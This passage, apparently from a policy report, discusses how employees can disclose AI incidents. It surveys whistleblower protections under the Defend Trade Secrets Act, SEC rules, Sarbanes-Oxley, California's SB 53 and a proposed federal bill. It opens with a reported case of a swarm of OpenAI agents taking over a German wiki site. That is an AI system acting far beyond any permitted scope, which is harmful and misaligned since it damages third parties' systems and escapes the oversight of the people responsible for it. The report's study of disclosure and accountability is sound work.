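### Employees

A reporting law still depends on the company to recognise and report an incident, though employees can contradict the company. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI had declined to disclose the incident, according to Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after the story appeared. The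 company's confirmation makes the employees' account persuasive, but it remains unclear when senior executives found out.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. Until May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

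The letter's complaint applies to voluntary briefings because an employee who knows that an executive gave a senator a selective account may have no crime to report.

What employees can safely disclose depends on the subject and the listener:

- **Suspected crimes.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect giving the same secret to a journalist.
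- **Securities fraud.** Employees of private and listed companies may go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to any member of Congress, which now includes Anthropic's staff.
- **Catastrophic risk.** SB 53 protects certain employees who tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
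- **Classified information.** None of these laws lets an employee with a security clearance give classified material to someone who isn't authorised to receive it.

SB 53's protection for staff disclosures covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety researcher who finds an alarming result, but probably not a product engineer who knows that a demonstration for senators worked only on the twentieth attempt. The engineer's disclosure may also fall outside the protection if the demonstration didn't involve a catastrophic risk.

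Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect more people. It would cover employees and contractors who tell Congress or federal agencies about a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They wouldn't have to show that the danger was illegal. An employee could tell a committee that a company had played down a dangerous test result, but someone who reported only that an executive had oversold a model's usefulness would still be taking a risk.
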